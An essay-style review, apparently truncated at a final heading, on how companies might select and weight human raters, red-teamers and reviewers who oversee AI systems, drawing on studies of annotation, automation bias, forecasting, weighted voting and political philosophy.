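Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, recruited 165 Americans to classify political texts according to written rules. Each person answered one question about each of 20 texts, such as whether a speech at the United Nations presented climate change as a security threat. The researchers, who are doctoral students, had classified the same texts themselves, and the recruits agreed with them 65% of the time on average.

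People who followed the news at least a few times a week agreed with the researchers about 6 percentage points more often than others did, and graduates about 5 points more often than non-graduates. People who could say what a party manifesto is also agreed 6 points more often, though this could have been chance. But some people had harder tasks than others. After the researchers adjusted for that, all three differences shrank to between 2 and 3 points, and none was distinguishable from zero.

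The sample is too small to rule out a useful effect, since the graduates' true advantage could be anything from about −5 to +11 points. The test of political knowledge was a single question that 149 of the 165 people got right, so it could hardly have separated the well informed from the rest. Agreeing with three doctoral students is also not the same as being correct, and when deciding whether a speech in parliament was emotive, the students agreed with one another no better than chance.

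Rewriting the instructions had a clearer effect. When the researchers added better definitions and rules for borderline cases to one task, chance-corrected agreement among the three students rose from about 0.27 to 0.64, and disagreement among the lay raters fell by almost a third. A company could try this in an afternoon without testing its raters.

### Reviewing an AI's decisions

Many overseers check one AI decision after another, and their employers can watch how they work. In *Knowing What You Know* (2026), Priyanka Sinha and Sugam Pandey of the accounting software company Docyt studied the records of an AI system that sorts businesses' financial transactions into categories. A bookkeeper then confirms or corrects each one. The records cover 541,621 decisions by 483 bookkeepers over six months. Bookkeepers confirmed the AI's proposed category in 71% of them.

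They gave each bookkeeper a score for looking like an expert, separately for each client:

score = 0.4 × review time + 0.3 × (1 − share of own decisions later reversed) + 0.3 × consistency

Decisions that took between 30 seconds and 5 minutes earned full marks for review time. Consistency meant making long runs of the same choice, whether to confirm or correct. The researchers then checked how many corrections no other bookkeeper later overturned. The share was 68.8% for the bookkeepers who looked most expert and 98.7% for the others.

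Sinha and Pandey attribute this to overconfidence. Among bookkeepers who rarely changed their minds, one group's corrections survived 99.2% of the time and another's only 5.2%, though the second group looked slightly more expert. How long a bookkeeper had worked with a client made almost no difference, with survival between 98.5% and 99.4% from the first week to beyond the sixteenth.

This is a useful warning against judging people by how decisive they look, but the figures need careful reading. The researchers sorted people into the two groups by whether at least 85% of their corrections survived, so the groups had to differ on survival. The low figures also rest on few corrections. About 98.4% of all 157,000 corrections survived, so roughly 2,500 were overturned. Even if all of them came from the overconfident group's 577 pairings of a bookkeeper and a client, that would be just over four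 per pairing. The 68.8% must be an average that weights a pairing with a handful of corrections the same as one with hundreds.

Survival is also an imperfect substitute for correctness, since the second bookkeeper may be the one who is wrong, or may never look. It does not count false approvals, the mistake an overseer is most likely to make. A bookkeeper who confirmed every proposal without reading it would lose nothing on survival and would get a perfect score for consistency. The finding about tenure is similarly limited because it counts weeks with one client, so someone with twenty years of experience starts at zero with each new business.

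Sinha and Pandey conclude that the quality to look for is calibration, the match between how confident people are and how often they are right. That may be true, but they did not ask the bookkeepers how confident they were. They define a well-calibrated reviewer as one who corrects the AI when, and only when, it is wrong, which most people would call accuracy.

### Finding faults

Failed attempts do little harm in red-teaming, so a red-teamer who fails nine times and then finds a serious flaw is still useful, whereas a rater who is wrong half the time is not. A red team's value to the company depends on how many different flaws the whole team finds. Suppose Ana and Ben each find the same eight flaws in a model, while Carla finds five others. If the company keeps only its two highest scorers, Ana and Ben, it will learn about eight flaws instead of the 13 that Ana and Carla would have found.

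This makes varied knowledge more valuable than it is in rating, where a company may average out the differences. In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) worked with 20 South Koreans who had attended universities outside Seoul, which many Koreans look down on. The participants drew on discrimination they had experienced to try to get chatbots to express this prejudice, and succeeded in 52 of 82 attempts. An outsider might not think of the same situations, or might mistake a biased answer for a fair comment about merit.

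Kim and colleagues didn't compare the group with graduates of prestigious universities, so it's unclear whether 52 successes is a lot. They cite earlier studies in which people rated the same conversation as more harmful when it stereotyped their own group, and others in which medical professionals found clinical risks that technical teams had overlooked. Drawing on lived experience left some participants stressed and thinking worse of their own group, though the work also gave them a sense of purpose. The researchers had screened out seven applicants who showed signs of trauma.

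Practitioners also value subject knowledge. One red-teamer in *Organization Matters* (2025) said that experts from different fields need to supply the first examples before anyone can automate the work. Training also shapes what people look for. In interviews for *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), some researchers treated red-teaming as a search through as many prompts as possible, while others saw it as a social activity that takes place over a conversation. A team with only one kind of researcher would probably miss some of what the other kind finds.

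There is less evidence about creativity and practice. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, cite experiments in which telling people to be creative helped them generate ideas, though the effect depended on their other constraints. These experiments tested an instruction rather than differences in how creative people are. Practice ought to help red-teamers, who see immediately whether an attempt has worked, more than raters, who usually never learn whether a judgment was right. *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming* (2025) argues that companies should develop red-teamers' skills, but also notes that the field has no standard definition of success. Without one, it is hard to show that anybody has improved.

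Red-teaming results also depend on the instructions. Feffer and colleagues took instructions from five real exercises, varied them, and had an AI attacker follow each version against five models, for 22,500 attacks in all. Instructions with examples led to more successful attacks, while those that defined the harm explicitly led to fewer. People may respond differently from an AI, but a company that compares two red-teamers should at least give them the same instructions.

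Maturity could help people rate responses but hinder them in red-teaming. Someone who thinks hard about the interests of everyone affected may be a considerate rater. A red-teamer needs to imagine what a cruel or desperate person would ask, and to keep trying after a refusal. This is a guess, because no study has compared people's maturity scores with how well they do both jobs.

### Live supervision and over-reliance

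The main danger in live supervision is that people accept the AI's answer when it is wrong. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify breast scans using suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. Some suggestions were deliberately wrong.

| Radiologists | Accuracy when the suggestion was right | Accuracy when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
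| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience more than doubled radiologists' chance of getting a scan right despite bad advice, so it matters who supervises. But even the most experienced radiologists were wrong more often than right when the advice was bad. Knowing about AI isn't enough either. In a 2025 trial by Qazi and colleagues, physicians who had taken a course on using AI diagnosed written cases with advice from ChatGPT. Those whose advice contained planted errors scored 73% on average, compared with 85% for those whose advice did not.

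Changing how people work with AI can reduce their over-reliance on it. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested several ways of making people think before they accepted an AI's recommendation, such as having them decide for themselves first. People then followed wrong recommendations less often than when they were only given an explanation with the recommendation. Those who enjoy thinking hard benefited most, which is some evidence for selecting on a personal trait. People liked the most effective designs least, so a company that asked its staff which design to adopt might well choose a worse one.

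Time and authority limit what even an excellent supervisor can do. The harm a supervisor prevents depends on the share of errors they see, multiplied by the share of those they notice and the share of those they can still stop. In the first stage of the Utah pilot, physicians approve every prescription in advance, so a physician who notices 60% of faults would stop 60% of them. In the last stage, physicians review a 10% sample each month, so a physician who notices 90% of faults would find only 9% of those that cause no obvious trouble, possibly weeks after the patient began treatment.

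When a supervisor can't check everything, it helps to choose the right cases. Sinha and Pandey trained a program to predict which of an AI's transaction categories a bookkeeper would correct. If people reviewed only the 20% of transactions that the program found most doubtful, they would see about 71% of the errors that bookkeepers had corrected. If they chose the 20% by the AI's stated confidence instead, they would see about 64%. The next table combines these figures with two imaginary reviewers.

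| How the company chooses 20% of cases | Errors found by a reviewer who notices 70% | Errors found by a reviewer who notices 90% |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 14% | 18% |
| By the AI's own confidence | 45% | 57% |
| By the prediction program | 50% | 64% |

The weaker reviewer with well-chosen cases finds nearly three times as many errors as the stronger reviewer with random ones. But even when the cases are well chosen, hiring the stronger reviewer raises the share of errors found from 50% to 64%. A company can do both, but it would make sense to improve how it chooses cases first, because that affects every reviewer it hires.

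### Selection by results

Forecasting tournaments are the best-known attempt to find people with good judgment by their results. In the Good Judgment Project, which ran from 2011 to 2015 with funding from American intelligence agencies, thousands of volunteers estimated the chances of events such as elections and wars. Each year the organisers named the most accurate 2% "superforecasters". According to Tetlock and Gardner's *Superforecasting* (2015), about 70% of them were still in the top 2% the following year, when hardly any would have been if accuracy were luck.

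The scoring rewards calibration as well as accuracy. For a yes-or-no question, a common version squares the gap between the stated probability and what happened, so lower scores are better. Suppose two people are each right on 80 of 100 questions. One says she is 80% sure every time and scores 0.16 on average, while the other says he is 99% sure and scores about 0.20. A manager would be wiser to rely on the first, because her stated confidence shows how often she is likely to be wrong.

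*The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers and colleagues, 2015) examined 743 people who had together made more than 150,000 forecasts. The most accurate forecasters tended to score higher on tests of reasoning, know more about politics and be more open-minded. Training in probability, working in teams and updating forecasts often also helped. A company that selected people only for their traits would miss the gains it could get by teaching them.

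AI has now largely caught up with top human forecasters. In September 2026, AI systems took the first two places in the Metaculus Cup, an open forecasting contest (AFP, *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, 2026). On a separate set of questions from May to August, a team of ten professional forecasters led a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie (Ben Wilson, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, 2026). The gap had been 20 points in spring 2025.

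A human forecaster who is no more accurate than the AI can still help a company oversee it if they make different mistakes, because their disagreements with the AI show where to look more closely. A forecaster who reads the same news and reaches the same conclusions as the AI would add much less, however good their record.

Forecasting also has the advantage that its answers can eventually be checked against what happened, unlike most AI feedback. Trusting good forecasters on questions that have no answers requires the further assumption that their skill carries over.

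### Work samples and other tests

For tasks that have right answers, the simplest selection test is a sample of the work. In the earlier hiring example, where the average applicant would catch 60 of 100 dangerous answers, the company could ask applicants to judge some answers it has already checked, and hire those who catch the most dangerous ones. Some of the difference between applicants' scores is due to luck, and a longer test reduces the effect of luck.

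| How the company selects the top fifth | Predictive validity | Average number caught per rater |
|---|---|---|
| Maturity test | 0.20 | 62.8 |
| Ability test | 0.40 | 65.6 |
| Work sample with 10 dangerous answers | 0.44 | 66.1 |
| Work sample with 25 | 0.59 | 68.2 |
| Work sample with 100 | 0.77 | 70.7 |

In this example, judging ten dangerous answers beats both other tests. The figures are a best case, because they hold only if the sample exactly matches the job and applicants behave normally during the test. The company would also have to include safe answers and count false alarms.

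Real work samples do less well. *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reviewed research on many kinds of jobs and put the validity of work samples at 0.33. The figure was 0.31 for ability tests, 0.40 for job knowledge tests and 0.42 for structured interviews, in which every applicant answers the same questions. Most of that research measured performance by managers' ratings. Managers notice many things besides accuracy, so a work sample should predict error-catching better than it predicts their ratings.

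Ten answers would also be too few in medicine. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a classic finding that a physician's performance on one case is a poor predictor of performance on the next. A company should therefore use many short cases from across the field instead of two or three elaborate ones.

A track record is a work sample that grows over time. If a company mixes answers it has already checked into the normal workload, it can measure how people perform under the time pressure and boredom of the real job, which no entrance test reproduces. It can also ask them how sure they are and measure their calibration directly. Calibration isn't enough, since someone who says "50%" about everything can be perfectly calibrated without helping anyone tell which answers are right. But among people with similar accuracy, the better calibrated know when to ask for a second opinion. Sinha and Pandey cite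 research in which repeated feedback on results improved calibration. Raters get little of this feedback in ordinary work, which may be one reason the bookkeepers' survival rates barely rose with time.

General tests of thinking are easier to give, but less like the work itself. Reasoning tests have right answers, so applicants can't raise their scores by describing themselves well, although they could cheat with a chatbot if nobody is watching. Questionnaires on actively open-minded thinking ask people whether they agree, for example, that one should consider evidence against one's beliefs, and any applicant can see which answer the employer wants.

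Measures of wise reasoning come closest to what advocates of maturity tests are looking for. Researchers ask people to recall a recent conflict and say how far they considered other viewpoints, accepted the limits of their knowledge or looked for a compromise. These measures are also self-reports. In *Wise Reasoning in the Face of Everyday Life Challenges*, Grossmann, Gerlach and Denissen (2016) had people keep a diary and found that the same person reasoned much more wisely on some occasions than on others. A company might therefore get more from prompting raters to consider another viewpoint before each difficult judgment than from hiring people who say they usually do.

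## How much extra weight could a maturity score justify?

Once a company has hired its raters, it must decide how much each vote should count. *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* (Shmuel Nitzan and Jacob Paroush, 1982) gives a rule for finding the best weights when questions have a right answer. The rule requires each rater's accuracy, p, the share of such questions the rater gets right.

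### The best weights when there is a right answer

Suppose several raters each say whether a chatbot's answer is dangerous or safe.

1. Before anyone votes, the two possibilities are equally likely, so the odds of danger are 1 to 1.
2. A rater with 90% accuracy says "dangerous" about 90% of dangerous answers and 10% of safe ones. Hearing "dangerous" from this rater therefore multiplies the odds by 9. In general, the factor is p/(1 − p).
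3. If the raters make their mistakes independently, the company can multiply the odds by the factor for every "dangerous" vote and divide by it for every "safe" vote.
4. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. Each vote then adds or subtracts a fixed amount, and the verdict is "dangerous" if the total is above zero.

The fixed amount is the rater's weight:

weight = ln(p / (1 − p))

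| Accuracy | Weight |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 60% | 0.41 |
| 75% | 1.10 |
| 90% | 2.20 |
| 99% | 4.60 |

Someone who guesses at random gets no weight, and someone who is usually wrong gets a negative weight, because the company can learn from their vote by believing the opposite. Each person's weight depends only on their accuracy, not on who else is voting.

We can easily drop the assumption of even odds. If only 5% of answers are dangerous, a single "dangerous" vote from a rater who is right 90% of the time raises the chance of danger to just 32%. The company might still block the answer, because missing a danger is worse than a false alarm. *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies* (Shapley and Grofman, 1984) explains that the base rate of danger and the relative harm of each error change how large a majority the group should require, but not the individual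 weights.

### One good rater among five

If a panel has one rater at 90% accuracy and four at 60%, a majority with equal votes is right 79% of the time. Under the rule, the best rater has a weight of 2.20 and the other four have a combined weight of 1.62, so the best rater always decides and the panel is right 90% of the time. But if the company gives the large weight to one of the 60% raters by mistake, that person always decides and accuracy falls to 60%.

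The company has to pick the right person at least 62% of the time to beat equal voting. It would probably not reach that rate by using a maturity test. Suppose a fifth of raters are 90% accurate, the rest are 60% accurate, and test scores correlate with accuracy at 0.20. The table compares ways of choosing who decides.

| Who decides | Chance that this is the best rater | Panel's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
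| A rater chosen at random | 20% | 66% |
| The rater with the highest maturity score | 34% | 70% |
| Everyone, with equal votes | – | 79% |
| The rater with the best score on ten questions with known answers | 83% | 85% |
| The best rater, known for certain | 100% | 90% |

Following the most mature rater is better than following a random one but worse than letting everybody vote. Ten test questions are enough to reverse that result.

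The best weights don't always put one person in charge. In an example from Shapley and Grofman, two members of a group are right 90% of the time and three are right 60% of the time. A simple majority vote is right 87.7% of the time, and either of the two strongest members alone is right 90% of the time, but a vote with the best weights is right 92.7% of the time. Under those weights, the two strongest members decide when they agree, and the other three break the tie when they don't. Many different weights would produce the same decisions, so small errors in the weights often do no harm in a small group.

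### What a correlation of 0.20 justifies

Most pools of raters vary less than these panels. Suppose average accuracy is 75%, with a standard deviation of 7 percentage points, and the maturity test again correlates at 0.20 with accuracy. Each standard deviation on the test then raises expected accuracy by 0.20 × 7 = 1.4 points. Someone two standard deviations above the average score has an expected accuracy of 77.8%, and someone two below has 72.2%. Their weights are 1.25 and 0.95, so the first person's vote should count only about 1.3 times as much as the second's.

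| Correlation between test and accuracy | Expected accuracy, two SDs above average | Expected accuracy, two SDs below | Ratio of weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 76.4% | 73.6% | 1.1 |
| 0.20 | 77.8% | 72.2% | 1.3 |
| 0.40 | 80.6% | 69.4% | 1.7 |
| 0.60 | 83.4% | 66.6% | 2.3 |
| 0.80 | 86.2% | 63.8% | 3.2 |

Differences this small rarely change a decision. At a correlation of 0.20, three raters at the top of this range have a combined weight of 3.76, and four at the bottom have 3.82. So in a panel of three, five or seven people whose scores all lie within the range, the weighted vote would always match a simple majority.

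Votes in proportion to scores would be far too unequal. On the Defining Issues Test (DIT), with an average P score of 45 and a standard deviation of 12, people two standard deviations above and below the average would score 69 and 21. The first would get 3.3 times as much influence as the second, a ratio that would be appropriate if the test correlated with accuracy at about 0.80.

That excess can make the combined result less accurate. Manfredi (2026) proves in *Endogenous Epistemic Weighting under Heterogeneous Information* that giving more weight to more competent voters raises the average quality of the votes counted. But unequal weights also make the result depend on fewer people, so their individual mistakes are less likely to cancel out. With weights proportional to P scores, the average vote would be right 75.4% of the time instead of 75%, but a large pool would lose about as much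 accuracy as if the company had dismissed three to five of every 100 raters. The best weights for this test would improve accuracy, but only about as much as hiring one more rater for every 200.

The case for weighting is stronger on very hard questions. If average accuracy were 55% instead of 75%, the same test would justify a ratio of about 3.6, because the low scorer would be hardly better than a coin toss. But the high scorer would be right only 58% of the time, so the company would do better to look for people who know the subject.

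### Estimating accuracy directly

A company can estimate each rater's accuracy from their record on answers it has already checked, instead of inferring it from a personality or reasoning test. But in a small sample, a rater might get ten out of ten, and the formula gives an infinite weight to an apparent accuracy of 100%. Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, show how to avoid this by combining each record with what the company already knows about the pool. In the pool with 75% average accuracy, that means adding about 28 imaginary right answers and 9 wrong ones to everyone's record. Someone with ten out of ten then has an estimated accuracy of about 80%, and someone with five out of ten about 70%. Their weights differ by a factor of 1.7, which is more than the maturity test could justify. After 100 questions, the weights of people with 90 and 60 right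 would differ by a factor of 3.1.

In one of Berend and Kontorovich's simulations, the uncorrected formula beat a cruder, more cautious set of weights only with about 60 or more test questions per person. The corrected version did best throughout.

Roger Cooke developed a method for weighting experts when they estimate quantities they can't pin down to a single precise number. Experts first answer "seed" questions from their own field whose answers the organisers know or will soon learn. One question asked how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for salmonella. For each quantity, experts give a middle estimate and a range that they are 90% sure contains the truth. They earn weight if the truth falls inside their ranges about as often as they said it would, and if the ranges are narrow enough to be useful.

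In *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020) reviewed 49 studies with 530 experts. They calculated weights from some of the seed questions and tested them on the rest. The weighted panels scored better than equally weighted ones in 42 of the 49. To check whether the experts differed by more than chance, they shuffled answers among the members of each panel 1,000 times. The differences were usually too large for chance to explain, though they estimate that chance might be enough in about a fifth of the studies. Cooke has an interest in the result, but his evidence that track records are informative is much stronger than any available for maturity scores.

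Even good seed questions can lead a company to trust too few people. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) reports simulations with eight experts and 20 seed questions. Tuning the weights to perform as well as possible on the seed questions gave nearly all the weight to one or two experts, and the panel did little or no better on new questions than an equally weighted one. Without the tuning, the weighted panel's error score was 13% to 19% lower than with equal weights.

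Like any work sample, Cooke's method also depends on performance carrying over from the seed questions to the real ones.

When nobody has the answers, a company can estimate accuracy from the way raters' labels overlap. Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published the standard method in 1979. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) sets out its two alternating steps, which usually start from the majority's answers:

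1. Treat the current best guesses as the truth, and estimate how often each rater makes each kind of mistake.
2. Use those error rates to recalculate the probability of each possible answer for every item.

The computer repeats the steps until the numbers settle. Tracking each kind of mistake separately helps because a rater's two verdicts can deserve different weights. Suppose a nervous rater flags 95% of dangerous answers but also 50% of safe ones. A flag from this rater nearly doubles the odds that an answer is dangerous, while a "safe" verdict cuts those odds to a tenth of what they were.

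The Dawid–Skene method works only if every item has one true answer, raters make their mistakes independently, and enough of them label the same items. If most raters share a misconception, the method will count it as the truth. If one of Anthropic's early workers had clicked on the broken links that most colleagues overlooked, and marked down the replies containing them, the method would have rated that careful worker as unreliable. Comparing the workers' ratings with a few checked answers would reveal the mistake.

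A company might instead try to measure how much each person improves the final AI system. Sinha and Pandey tried this with their bookkeepers, but the estimated contributions correlated with the number of labels each person had supplied (0.24) and not with any measure of quality. Several bookkeepers usually agreed on a recurring type of transaction, so removing one of them rarely changed the majority's answer.

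### Raters who make the same mistakes

Independence is the assumption most likely to fail. When a company averages numerical ratings, *Why Are Experts Correlated?* gives a formula for how many independent raters a correlated group is worth:

equivalent number = J / (1 + (J − 1) × ρ)

Here J is the number of raters and ρ is the correlation between their errors. If ρ is 0.30, ten raters are worth 2.7 independent ones, and 100 are worth 3.3. Another thousand similar raters would add almost nothing. But if the ten came from two groups of five, with errors still correlated at 0.30 within each group but uncorrelated between the groups, they would be worth 4.5.

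Selecting raters by maturity could be counterproductive if it makes their errors more correlated. People with high DIT scores tend to have more education and more liberal views, so they may also share blind spots. Suppose selecting high scorers raised the correlation between ten raters' errors from 0.10 to 0.20. The group would then be as accurate as 3.6 independent raters instead of 5.3. To make up for this, each person's errors would need about a third less variance, a far bigger improvement than a weak test is likely to produce. Nobody has measured whether selection would raise the correlation that much, but a company could find out by comparing raters' mistakes on questions with known answers.

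People can also make the same mistakes because they copy someone else. *Thirteen Theorems in Search of the Truth* (Grofman, Owen and Feld, 1983) considers a large group in which everyone has 60% accuracy and a fifth of the votes follow one opinion leader. Out of 1,000 voters, 200 copy the leader, and the other 800 split 480 to 320 in favour of the right answer, a lead of 160. When the leader is wrong, the 200 copied votes overturn that lead. The group is therefore right only as often as the leader, 60% of the time, although 1,000 independent voters would almost never be wrong. Many raters quietly consulting the same chatbot could have the same effect.

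Shapley and Grofman suggest grouping people with related errors into blocs, working out each bloc's verdict, and then weighting the blocs. For AI judges, Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, account for the correlations directly. They give an example in which a method that assumes independence gives the wrong answer a probability close to 1, even though it uses the correct error rates for every judge.

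Experiments with AI judges also suggest that a company shouldn't discard weaker members too quickly. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (Li, 2026) combined the votes of 174 automated judges and used questions with known answers to turn those votes into probabilities. Using all the judges gave better probabilities than using only the five most accurate, because disagreement from the weaker judges showed which cases were uncertain. Without this adjustment, however, dropping weak judges could improve accuracy. Human raters also cost more than automated ones, so keeping every human rater might not be worth the money.

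Weights matter most when members differ a lot in ability. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (Zheng and Zhang, 2026) applied weights like Cooke's to AI models answering a difficult multiple-choice exam. For three similarly strong models, the weights raised accuracy from 87.0% under majority vote to 88.0%. In a mixed panel of seven, they raised it from 84.2% to 87.8%, but the best model alone scored 88.0%, so the weights mainly undid the damage from adding weaker models.

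### When there is no right answer

The rule can't be used to weight votes on whether a cartoon of a religious figure is offensive, because it depends on each voter's accuracy, and voters have no accuracy to measure when a question has no correct answer. Maturity scores wouldn't solve this, because there would be no way to work out how much weight a score deserved.

Shapley and Grofman propose defining the "correct" choice in such cases as the one an infinitely large group would make by majority vote. That is reasonable if a company wants to predict majority opinion, but a devout rater who agreed with the majority on only 40% of cartoons would get a weight of −0.41. Each time she called a cartoon offensive, the system would count her objection as evidence that it was harmless. Shapley and Grofman also suggest letting experts rate one another's competence, but on a moral question people may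 give high ratings to those who agree with them.

Jury learning, which Mitchell Gordon and colleagues introduced in 2022, makes the choice of weights explicit. As Xu and Jurgens describe it, a model learns to predict each rater's vote from the content and the rater's labelling habits and demographic details. The developer then chooses who sits on the jury, and the system predicts their votes.

Suppose devout raters find a cartoon harmful and others don't. A jury of twelve would vote 10 to 2 that the cartoon is harmless if two seats went to devout people, and would tie if six did. In the earlier example of 100 raters, a maturity cut-off reduced the devout share from 20% to 13% without anyone having to propose or defend the change. With jury learning, the developer would have to write down the number of seats, and other people could object to it. A company could also reserve some seats for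 people with high maturity scores and show how the verdicts changed.

The predictions may be wrong, especially for groups with few raters in the data. Xu and Jurgens warn that adding demographic information sometimes improves models only slightly. Jury learning also does not settle who should get the seats, which depends on whether there are good moral reasons to depart from equal votes.

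## Would it be legitimate and lawful to give some people more say?

Whether fairness requires giving all raters equal votes depends on what the company wants from them. People hired to apply a company's policy have no obvious right to an equal say in what the policy should be. But a company that claims to be consulting the public needs a stronger justification for giving some people's answers more weight than others'.

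### What are raters for?

Coyne distinguishes three roles for raters, which lead to different conclusions about maturity testing. For example, a rater might have to say whether a joke about nuns that a chatbot wrote for a retirement party is harmful.

In the extension model, the rater should answer as the company's designers would if they had time to look at every joke. Raters could be asked, "Which best fits company policy?" If a rater and the designers disagree, the designers can overrule the rater. A maturity test is of little use here because the company can check agreement directly, as OpenAI did in 2022. A rater who reasons in a more principled way than the designers might be more inclined to depart from their policy. The exception is when the designers want to know whether a joke really hurts people, regardless of their own opinion of it. Coyne would then choose raters who can judge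 that, even if they don't think like the designers.

In the evidence model, the rater tells the designers something they don't already know, such as whether the joke will hurt people. Coyne would choose raters for this role by their expertise or judgment, and would let the company exclude people who lack it. The case for a maturity test is strongest here, provided that high scorers judge harm more accurately. However, people are often the best judges of what will hurt them, so a Catholic rater may notice something in the joke that a more mature outsider misses.

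Raters can also supply evidence about public opinion, such as whether most people would find the joke offensive. The simplest way to find out is to ask a representative sample. Removing low scorers would distort the sample, just as polling only graduates would distort an election forecast. A few people may be unusually good at predicting what others think, but the company should find them by comparing their predictions with polls.

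In the authority model, raters decide whether the chatbot should be allowed to write such jokes. Their decision counts because they represent the public, even if nobody can show that it is correct. Coyne compares them to a "mini-legislature" and sets two conditions. The group must be random or representative, and the company must agree to be bound by its decisions. A maturity cut-off would break the first condition. Coyne allows that small minorities may deserve more influence than their numbers give them, but this is to represent them properly, not because of how well they reason.

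These roles can overlap. Coyne borrows an example from the philosopher David Estlund, who points out that people have reason to accept a jury's verdict both because it tends to be right and because the jurors are ordinary citizens chosen at random. Courts turn away jurors who can't follow the trial, so a company could reasonably set a minimum standard for a representative panel too. But a cut-off that admitted only the top fifth of applicants would go far beyond that.

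A company can also misdescribe the role its raters play. Suppose it announces that thoughtful people from all walks of life decided how its chatbot discusses religion, when it had removed those who disagreed with its researchers. Coyne warns that such descriptions make the designers appear less responsible for harm, even though they have kept control. A maturity test could make this worse, because the company could excuse harm more convincingly by saying that its wisest raters had approved the chatbot's behavior.

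### Splitting the task

Coyne recommends dividing the rating task into separate questions and choosing people differently for each. Suppose a woman asks a chatbot whether her dying father should seek help to end his life. Applying this advice to the chatbot's answer might look like this:

| Question | Whom to ask | Would a maturity test help? |
|---|---|---|
| Are the medical and legal facts right? | Doctors and lawyers | Only if it adds something to a test of their knowledge |
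| Would the wording offend people? | A representative sample of the community | No, it would distort the sample |
| Should the chatbot take a side on assisted dying? | A representative panel with power to decide | No, the panel would stop being representative |
| Should the tone be warm or formal? | People who know the company's style | No, the company can choose its own style |

The table doesn't cover whether the advice is wise, which is the question that matters most to advocates of maturity tests. If some advice is wiser than other advice regardless of what anyone thinks, raters can supply evidence about which advice is wiser, and a company has a reason to look for people who are good at recognising it. But Coyne thinks the evidence model is the wrong one if reasonable people keep disagreeing and no independent standard can settle the matter. The case for maturity testing therefore depends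 partly on whether there is moral knowledge that some people can have more of than others, which philosophers have long disputed.

Splitting the task also means someone must decide how much each quality counts, since one answer may be more accurate and another less offensive. Coyne acknowledges this problem and suggests asking again whether the designers, the experts or the public's representatives should set the weights. A company that sets them privately could undo much of what its panel decided.

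Some of the divisions are debatable too. Coyne would let the public's representatives decide whether a chatbot should say who won the 2020 American presidential election or refuse to answer. The result of that election is a fact, and a panel could vote to withhold it from people who need to know. It would be safer to let panels decide which opinions a chatbot may express but not which facts it may report.

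### The case for unequal votes

The English philosopher John Stuart Mill thought that everyone should have a vote but that better-educated people should have more than one. In *Thoughts on Parliamentary Reform* (1859) he suggested one vote for an unskilled labourer, two for a skilled one, perhaps three for a foreman, and five or six for a lawyer, doctor or clergyman. He argued that everyone with an interest in a shared matter deserves a say in it, but that justice doesn't require treating their opinions as equally good. He thought it was insulting to deny someone a vote, but not to give them fewer votes than someone wiser.

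Mill added safeguards in *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861). He considered occupation only a rough guide to ability, so he wanted examinations that would allow a poor person to earn extra votes. He also insisted that educated voters should never have enough votes to pass laws in their own interest against everyone else's wishes. A company that weighted raters by maturity could adopt a similar limit, so that high scorers could tip a close vote but never outvote all the others together. But a weak test could not justify giving a doctor five or six votes to a labourer's one. In the earlier example, a test with a correlation of 0.20 with accuracy supported a ratio of only about 1.3.

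The best-known modern advocate is the American philosopher Jason Brennan, whose book *Against Democracy* (2016) defends epistocracy, a system that gives more political power to people with more knowledge. Brennan starts from juries. If jurors convict someone without listening to the evidence, the defendant has a complaint even if most people would have voted the same way. He argues that citizens likewise have a right not to have incompetent voters force important decisions on them. By the same reasoning, a user who takes a dangerous dose on a chatbot's advice has a fair complaint against a company that trained the chatbot on careless ratings.

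One of Brennan's proposals would let everyone keep their vote. Voters would also take a short quiz on basic political facts and give their demographic details. Statisticians would then estimate how the same mix of people would have voted if they had all got full marks. A company could do this with its raters, using factual questions about medicine or law. The method would correct for ignorance while keeping each group's share of the vote, but it assumes that uninformed members of a group would agree with its informed members if they learned more.

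The method wouldn't work nearly as well with maturity scores. Learning a drug's maximum dose doesn't require anyone to change religion, so it makes sense to ask how a devout rater would vote after learning it. But the Defining Issues Test gives less credit to some religious reasons, so estimating how devout people would vote if they scored higher would partly mean estimating how they would vote if they were less devout.

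### Replies to Mill and Brennan

Estlund accepts that some people know more about politics than others, but denies that this gives them a right to rule. In *Democratic Authority* (2008), he imagines answering a would-be ruler: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A doctor may know that you should stop eating salt, but still has no right to take it off your table. For Estlund, political power needs a justification acceptable from every reasonable point of view, and reasonable people disagree about who is wise.

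He also argues that a test of competence may select for hidden biases. Educated people are more likely to come from particular classes and races, and that background may bias their judgment enough to cancel out the benefit of their education. Adjusting the votes to restore each group's share might not help, because educated people could share a bias that nobody has thought to measure. A company could balance its high scorers by sex, religion and nationality and still find that hardly any of them had ever depended on a food bank. If users asked about welfare benefits, those high scorers might approve advice that sounded sensible but was useless to someone with no money.

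Brennan replies that ordinary elections are biased too, and that poorly informed voters often don't know which policies would help people like them. This is a reasonable defence of testing factual knowledge, but it applies less well to maturity tests, which reward a way of reasoning. Estlund's suspicion is easier to answer on some tasks than on others. If high scorers catch dangerous drug advice more often, for patients of every background, a hidden bias can't be doing much damage on that task. Nobody can run that check on contested moral questions, so the people asking for extra power should have to justify it.

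### How far are raters like voters?

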